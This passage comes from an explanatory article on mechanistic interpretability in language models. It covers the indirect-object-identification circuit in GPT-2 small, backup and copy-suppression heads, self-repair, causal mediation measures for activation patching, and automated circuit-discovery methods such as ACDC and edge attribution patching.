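where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. Reversing only the position took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77. Both signals matter, but position matters more.

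With the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, the search led to four earlier heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and the team called them duplicate-token heads. The other two attend to the word after it, "went", as induction heads would. All four supply the position signal rather than the name. Patching in outputs with altered position information caused at least 88% of the drop seen for the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8%.

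Finally, the researchers took the induction heads' keys at "went" as the receiver and found two previous-token heads. On random text, these two had the highest scores in the model for attending one position back. A similar search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, written here as layer and head number, counting from zero:

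| Type | Heads | Main attention | Inferred role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Record which word came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to first "John" | Signal the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
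| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to earlier names | Lower the logits of those names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Replace missing name movers |

Together the heads find the names, rule out any that are repeated, and output the one that remains. The team also scored the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

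The evidence is better for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues used the weights to test whether the name movers copy names, but they did not do the same for the duplicate-token heads or work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout. Removing a single MLP block usually had little effect, but removing all of them after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task without them.

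### Heads that take over

Several types of head had more than one member, so the researchers checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over ABC prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When the team repeated path patching with the name movers knocked out, other heads now had large direct effects on the logits. The team added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers even before the knockout. The others are more varied, and one mostly attends to and copies the first "John".

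Patching one head at a time could not have revealed the backup heads. They contribute little while the name movers work, so patching a backup changes little. Patching a single name mover doesn't identify them either. Path patching to the logits freezes the other heads, so the backups can't compensate. Ordinary activation patching lets them compensate, but this only makes the name mover look less important.

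Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for such compensation on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit changed when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

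Self-repair can happen without a backup head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a useful head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. It helps explain why they saw self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later heads or MLP blocks to compensate for them.

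### Heads that lower the right answer

The first round of path patching also found two heads that make the model less likely to predict "Mary". Patching them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when those predictions are wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general function. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the same mechanism hurts performance because the copied name is correct.

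The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. In a simplified test of the head's attention, a predicted token best matched its own earlier appearance in 95.7% of cases. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output.

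That is unusually good coverage for one head across ordinary text. However, the test keeps the head's actual attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts, so it doesn't test whether the theory can predict how much attention each should get. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the suppression occurs.

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair, accounting for 39% of it on the IOI task. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. Backup heads work differently, attending more to "Mary" when the name movers no longer copy it.

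Wang and colleagues suggested that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models, trained without dropout, still show self-repair and weaker copy suppression.

### The circuit in other models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the search in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found the same main types of head. One difference was a negative head that attends only to the second "John". It helps the model by lowering the logit of "John", and it had the largest effect on the logit difference of any head.

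They also traced the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as for IOI. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the IOI task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The amount of overlap depends on the threshold for counting a head as important, but the intervention is good evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks. The "name mover" heads also copy colours, so their name is too narrow.

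In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuit through training in the Pythia models. They found the same broad procedure in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest had no duplicate-token heads. In that model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the steps of the procedure stayed about as important as before. Copy suppression helped in these models because it mainly lowered the score of the repeated name.

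Some of the labels are less certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a supposed previous-token head in the 160-million-parameter model. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Prompts that break the simple account

If the model rules out repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A similar sentence about John didn't increase errors. This supports the idea that the model detects repeats, but ruling out repeated names doesn't explain why the model still usually gets the answer right when both are repeated.

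Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ablated the rest of the model and ran the circuit alone on similar prompts that repeated both "John" and "Mary". Its logit difference was 2.72, higher than the full model's 2.12. This happened because the ablation cut off every input to the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so the circuit could mark only "John" as repeated. When the team searched for a circuit again using the new prompts, they found all the original heads, with some additional connections. The heads therefore generalise better than the connections first found between them.

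Even on the original task, GPT-2 small may not use a single mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which signals cause each head's attention. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. When the right name came second, several heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and name mover 9.9 used that signal. When the right name came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive, but the grouping does not depend on them. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both name orders, which would hide such a difference.

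### Why researchers keep using it

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, describes path patching as the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability. The IOI task spread along with path patching. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing the task: the answer is a single token, the templates make it easy to vary one thing at a time, and there is a detailed earlier account to compare with. The circuit also contains backup and negative heads, which a simple method is likely to miss. Developers of automatic search methods therefore check their results against this circuit.

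The circuit's fame has become a problem for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. Haklay and colleagues built such a system on Claude Opus 4.1 and found that the model could list the circuit's heads and their roles from memory. Its explanations during the task mostly avoided the published terms, so the memorisation was easy to overlook. The researchers then scrambled the experimental results to see whether the system needed them. Moderate scrambling made little difference, but performance fell substantially when the results were mostly noise, so memory alone could not account for its answers.

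## What a patching effect measures

In the made-up example of a single patched head, denoising recovered 75% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, while noising removed 25% of it. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects of the same head. Researchers define these effects with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than language models.

### From a drug trial to a language model

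Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it acts. Judea Pearl, whose 2001 paper "Direct and Indirect Effects" supplied the standard definitions, gave the example of a drug with a side effect. The drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, meaning that it lies on a path between the cause and the outcome. This gives three effects:

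- The total effect is the change in a patient's health when the patient takes the drug and everything else follows from that.
- The direct effect is the change when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it.

No trial can measure these effects in one person, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. A language model is easier to study because researchers can run it on both versions of a prompt and set any activation to its value from either run.

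Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to try this with language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They measured every effect as a proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" was about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the nurse prompt with only that neuron set to its value from the man prompt.

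They tested neurons on 2,873 prompts, which combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. For attention heads they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies the farmer. Here they changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads' attention weights.

The effects came from a small part of the model. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 heads had as large an indirect effect as all of them together, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them. On the profession prompts, the total effect was 112 in the trained model and only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

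Patching all the heads together had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, so the heads mostly acted independently. For neurons, the separate effects added up to 4.0, but the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret this as synergy, though part of the difference may come from measuring a ratio of probabilities. A hundred neurons that each raised the ratio by 4% would have separate effects adding up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 50, even if their effects on the logits only added. Whether components seem to interact therefore depends on the metric.

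The researchers were also surprised that the direct and indirect effects of the heads added up to roughly the total effect, because this doesn't have to happen in a nonlinear model.

### Noising, denoising and the difference between them

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component under study. $Y(a)$ is the metric on the clean run, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the metric when researchers run the clean prompt but patch in the component's corrupted activation. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

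$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction effect:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. In the made-up example, the logit difference was 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after either patch. The NIE is therefore 1, the PIE is 3 and INT is −2. INT is negative because the head has a smaller effect when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

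Authors use these names differently. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the effect defined above as the PIE, and so did Vig and colleagues, whose man prompt corresponds to $a$. The definitions above come from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which follows a later convention in statistics. A reader comparing two papers has to check which prompt the researchers ran and which one supplied the patch.

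The same four runs also give a direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if INT is zero.

Two logic gates, AND and OR, show the extreme cases. Each has two inputs, one from the component and one from the rest of the model. The clean prompt turns both inputs on, and the corrupted prompt turns both off. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is on.

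| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, component noised | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, component denoised | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Noising finds a component in an AND gate, because breaking either input breaks the output. It misses a component in an OR gate, because the other input keeps the output on. Denoising instead finds a component that is enough by itself and misses one that needs another component.

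### Why transformers always leave a bypass

In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each component. When researchers patch a head, later layers also receive everything that earlier components wrote to the stream, along with the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. This other information stays clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. Later layers combine it with the patched activation through attention, MLP blocks and normalisation, all of which are nonlinear.

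Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction effect can be written as

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is how much the bypass differs. The matrix $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore zero if the change of prompt doesn't affect the component, if it doesn't affect the bypass, or if the later layers simply add the two effects. If the prompts are very similar, both differences are small and INT usually is too. This probably explains the additive result for heads in the gender-bias study, where the two prompts differed by a single pronoun.

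To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked all the heads of several models by NIE and again by PIE, then compared the two lists with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the lists are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for making a verb agree with its subject, where the corrupted prompt only switches one word between singular and plural. For the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for completing a date range with a later year in GPT-2 XL.

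Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from human-written programs, because the right circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component, so a method can do well on these models without handling the interactions in a trained one.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a good place to study INT because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of its heads, partly by removing whole groups at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using unrelated names for the corrupted versions. These five heads show the main patterns:

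| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Name mover 9.9 behaves much like an input to an OR gate. In the corrupted run, nothing else supplies "Mary", so restoring this head has a very large effect. In the clean run, other heads also supply the name, so noising 9.9 alone does little damage. Ranking heads only by noising would put 9.9, the strongest name mover, in twelfth place.

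The S-inhibition and induction heads act more like inputs to an AND gate. They help the name movers avoid the repeated name, but avoiding it is useless in a corrupted run that doesn't contain "Mary". As a result, only one of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads ranks in the top 26 by PIE, while all nine do by NIE.

Very similar prompts make the two rankings agree, but both can still be incomplete. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, INT almost disappeared, and noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, had ranked second.

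The PIE also varied widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of its average.

### Ablating groups of heads

Individual scores are an even poorer guide to what happens when researchers ablate several components together. For two components,

$$\text{effect of ablating both} = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

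The cross-interaction, xINT, is how much one component's effect changes when the other is ablated. For AND and OR gates, its sign is the opposite of INT's. If $A$ and $B$ are the inputs of an AND gate, ablating either one breaks the output, so ablating both reduces the output by less than the sum of the two separate reductions, and xINT is −1. For an OR gate, xINT is +1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit evidently have different effects depending on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when it is, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated, because they were pushing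 the model towards the wrong name.

Cross-interactions between pairs of heads can explain why a particular head had a positive or negative INT. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head had a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on information from those other heads.

The results for the backup heads were less clear. Four of them resemble ordinary name movers and have a negative INT, but three of these barely changed when the name movers were removed, although a negative INT might suggest that they would matter more. The effect of backup head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). A negative INT shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model has the clean prompt, but it doesn't identify the heads that would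 take over. Researchers still have to ablate groups of heads to find those, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues say. They also already knew the groups in this circuit, which helped. INT would be much harder to interpret in a model where many components contribute to each function.

### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation, is one of the main reasons noising can underestimate a component's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

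They also use the terms "total effect" and "direct effect", but apply them to a component instead of the prompt. A layer's direct effect is how much its output directly contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, and its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

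When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Because the researchers ablated whole layers, they couldn't identify which heads were responsible.

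Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads and found that self-repair varied so much that they doubted it had a single explanation. The part of self-repair that comes from normalisation also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head, zeroing the output shrank the residual stream on every token they examined, while replacing the output with one from another text shrank it on about 91% of them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a common explanation after all. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half the effect on the verdict. They then moved the activations of these core neurons in steps from the value for one statement to the value for its opposite, rather than just removing the neurons. At each step they measured how much other neurons and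 directions contributed.

If a backup switches on only when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 units that the core could influence, the contribution instead changed roughly in a straight line with the core's signal. Most of them, 52, had a slope that worked against the core. These units oppose the core in the normal model, and weakening the core's signal also weakens their opposition. On this account, what looks like a backup switching on after an ablation is existing opposition getting weaker. Ordinary ablations also remove a different amount of signal on each prompt, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

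The stepwise experiment is a much better test than a single ablation, which can't distinguish a switch from a steady response. But it covers only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved like counterweights, so the account doesn't cover every backup in that circuit.

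*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that components oppose one another in normal use. It compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it adjusted the size of the correction to that layer's output. Ablating the earlier layer in such a model leaves the next one with less to correct, which can look like repair. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the self-repair in the IOI circuit must have another source.

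*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for heads that compensate when others are removed. It ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known group of heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. On the IOI task, removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

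This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups. The method therefore detects what replaces a particular group, but someone has to identify that group first.

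Self-repair may be less of a problem in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where ablation removed 0.5 logits of the heads' contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still short by about 0.38 logits.

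Much of the difference comes from copy suppression, in which some heads lower the logit of a name that the model already predicts. Suppression lowered the logit by about 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression for an ablation to remove. On this task, ablation can therefore underestimate a head's contribution more in a small model than in a large one. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second model family, but only for name retrieval.

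### Whether a head's effect carries over

Circuit explanations often treat the effect of one head as fixed. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, a researcher may assume that it would still do so after an upstream head had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption.

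They start with an idealised pair of heads. Let the number $a$ summarise the upstream head's output and $b$ the downstream head's, and let the downstream head respond in a straight line, $b = ma + c$. When researchers patch the upstream head, the downstream one recomputes and the pair stays on that line. When they patch the downstream head, $a$ stays at its clean value $a_0$. Now take any formula for the model's output and add the term

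$$\lambda\,(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

One of the two brackets is zero in every state these experiments reach. The old and new formulas therefore fit all the data equally well, but their predictions differ when both heads change.

The number of such gaps grows quickly with the number of heads. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and experiments of this kind can determine only seven combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five heads the share is 71.4%. Real connections aren't perfectly linear, and in 185 runs on three trained models, no cubic formula was completely undetectable by single-site patching. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection produced a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when both places were patched at once.

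Kadu and colleagues propose running the missing combinations directly. If $Y(u, v)$ is the metric with the two heads' outputs set to $u$ and $v$, and 0 stands for each head's clean output, they calculate

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

This has the same form as INT, but it is for two specific heads instead of one head and everything around it. It is zero when the downstream head has the same effect whether or not the upstream head has changed.

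Researchers tested the connections from S-inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, but the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates. The margins in those criteria were fairly generous because the researchers set them after seeing the first results.

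This result shows only that later layers come close to adding the outputs of the S-inhibition head and the name mover. The S-inhibition head may still strongly affect the name mover, mainly by influencing where it attends, but the test blocks that influence by forcing the name mover's output to a chosen value. The result is also compatible with the large INT of head 9.9, which measures what happens when the whole prompt changes, including the input to every other name mover.

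The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish clearly from numerical error. The preregistered plan required every criterion to succeed, so Kadu and colleagues call the whole result exploratory. They also tried to predict the missing combinations by fitting a cubic formula to single-site data. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero, so it could not replace running the experiment.

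### Matching the intervention to the question

| Question | Intervention | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on this component while everything else works normally? | Noising (NIE) | Misses components that others can replace |
| Can this component bring the answer back by itself? | Denoising (PIE) | Misses components that need a partner |
| Does its effect depend on the state of the rest of the model? | Both, then subtract (INT) | Doesn't identify which other components are involved |
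| How much does it contribute without going through other heads? | Path patching to the final residual stream | Leaves out its influence on later heads |
| What takes over when it is gone? | Ablate it, then measure the other components again | Requires a known starting group |
| Does its effect stay the same when one upstream head changes? | The four-point test, with both outputs forced | Leaves out the upstream head's influence on what it writes |

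A study that does both noising and denoising can also report INT without any extra runs. Testing groups of heads takes much more compute. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than $10^{43}$ possible groups, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the groups even in this small model.

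## Searching for circuits automatically

Patching GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time takes 156 runs per pair of prompts, on top of the two original runs. Testing the connections between components takes far more runs, because each component reads from everything before it in the residual stream, and each head reads separately for its queries, keys and values. There are 31,320 connections into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the final logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total, 32,491. Averaging over a thousand pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs for one task in a very small model.

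### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with prompts and a metric, choose the units, and then patch repeatedly until they have removed everything unnecessary. The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching. It needs clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$:

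1. Start with the whole network as the candidate circuit.
2. Go to the output and take the connections into it one at a time, from the latest layer to the earliest.
3. Replace what the connection carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. Every connection removed so far stays corrupted too.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the candidate's. If the replacement raises it by less than $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
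5. Move back to the next component and repeat. Stop after the connections into the earliest one.

ACDC tests each connection only once, and each decision is final. Raising $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. If a component has lost all its outgoing connections, corrupting its inputs can't change the output, so ACDC removes its incoming connections too.

Because each test depends on earlier removals, the order of testing can affect the result. With an OR gate, for example, ACDC removes whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other. The circuit it returns works but omits half the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order changed their results.

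On a task where GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all from a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. The connections covered all five of that circuit's component types. On the IOI task, one run took eight minutes and found nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit.

ACDC missed the negative name movers in that run. It found them only at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 connections that also included heads outside the published circuit. When the team used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC missed these heads at every threshold. Corrupting a negative head raises the logit difference, so the algorithm removes the head.

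The choice of metric also affected ACDC's overall scores. Conmy and colleagues scored each search by how well it separated the connections in the hand-found circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Switching from KL divergence to the task's own metric lowered ACDC's score from 0.87 to 0.59 on IOI and from 0.85 to 0.46 on the task with years.

### Replacing the runs with a gradient

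ACDC saves the researcher's time but still needs a run for every connection. Nanda's attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of a patch. Let $z$ be an activation on the clean prompt, $z'$ its value on the corrupted prompt, and $m(z)$ the metric as a function of that activation, with the rest of the input unchanged. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$m(z') = m(z) + (z'-z)^\top \nabla m(z) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

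Dropping the higher-order terms leaves an estimate of the effect of noising:

$$m(z') - m(z) \approx (z'-z)^\top \nabla m(z)$$

The estimated effect of patching an activation is the corrupted activation minus the clean one, multiplied by the gradient of the metric. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every activation. The method also needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts, so it takes three passes in total, however many components the model has.

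The estimate is exact if the metric changes in a straight line between the two values. It can be badly wrong if the function levels off. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first receives

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is the difference between their scores. On the clean prompt $s$ is 6, so the attention is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt $s$ is −2 and the attention is 0.119. Patching therefore lowers the attention by 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The head looks irrelevant, although the patch moves most of its attention to another token.

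Mistakes like this one are worse than exaggerated effects. Researchers can patch the highest-ranked components properly and discard any that don't matter, but they won't check a component near the bottom of the list. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common causes of missed components and proposed a corrected method, AtP*.

The first cause is saturated attention, as in the example. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. It would therefore use the true drop of 0.88 there. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

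The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. AtP* repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. With the gradient blocked at the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1.00, so the component stands out. This needs a backward pass for every layer. The correction helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

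In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative the team tried, and AtP* did better still. The team also patched random groups of the remaining components to calculate an upper limit on the effects that the search could have missed. Checking every neuron activation individually would be infeasible, because Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion of them on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

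### Scoring every connection at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applies the same estimate to connections. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so corrupting the connection from $u$ to $v$ changes $v$'s input by $z'_u - z_u$. The score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

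where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Researchers then keep the connections with the largest absolute scores.

EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though it only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes exactly. The approximation was poor in a small model that completes Python documentation, where EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were typically about twice as large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes EAP's success to the search depending more on ranking the connections correctly than on estimating the sizes of their effects. Syed and colleagues got even better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections.

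EAP also fails when the metric is KL divergence from the clean output. Before any patch, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every connection scores zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at $K$ points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one, and uses the average:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

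Here $x$ and $x'$ are the starting vectors of the two prompts' tokens. Five points were enough in practice. In the attention example, five evenly spaced points have slopes of 0.240, 0.178, 0.054, 0.012 and 0.002. Their average is 0.097, which gives an estimated drop of 0.78. This is much closer to the true drop of 0.88 than the earlier estimate of 0.02.

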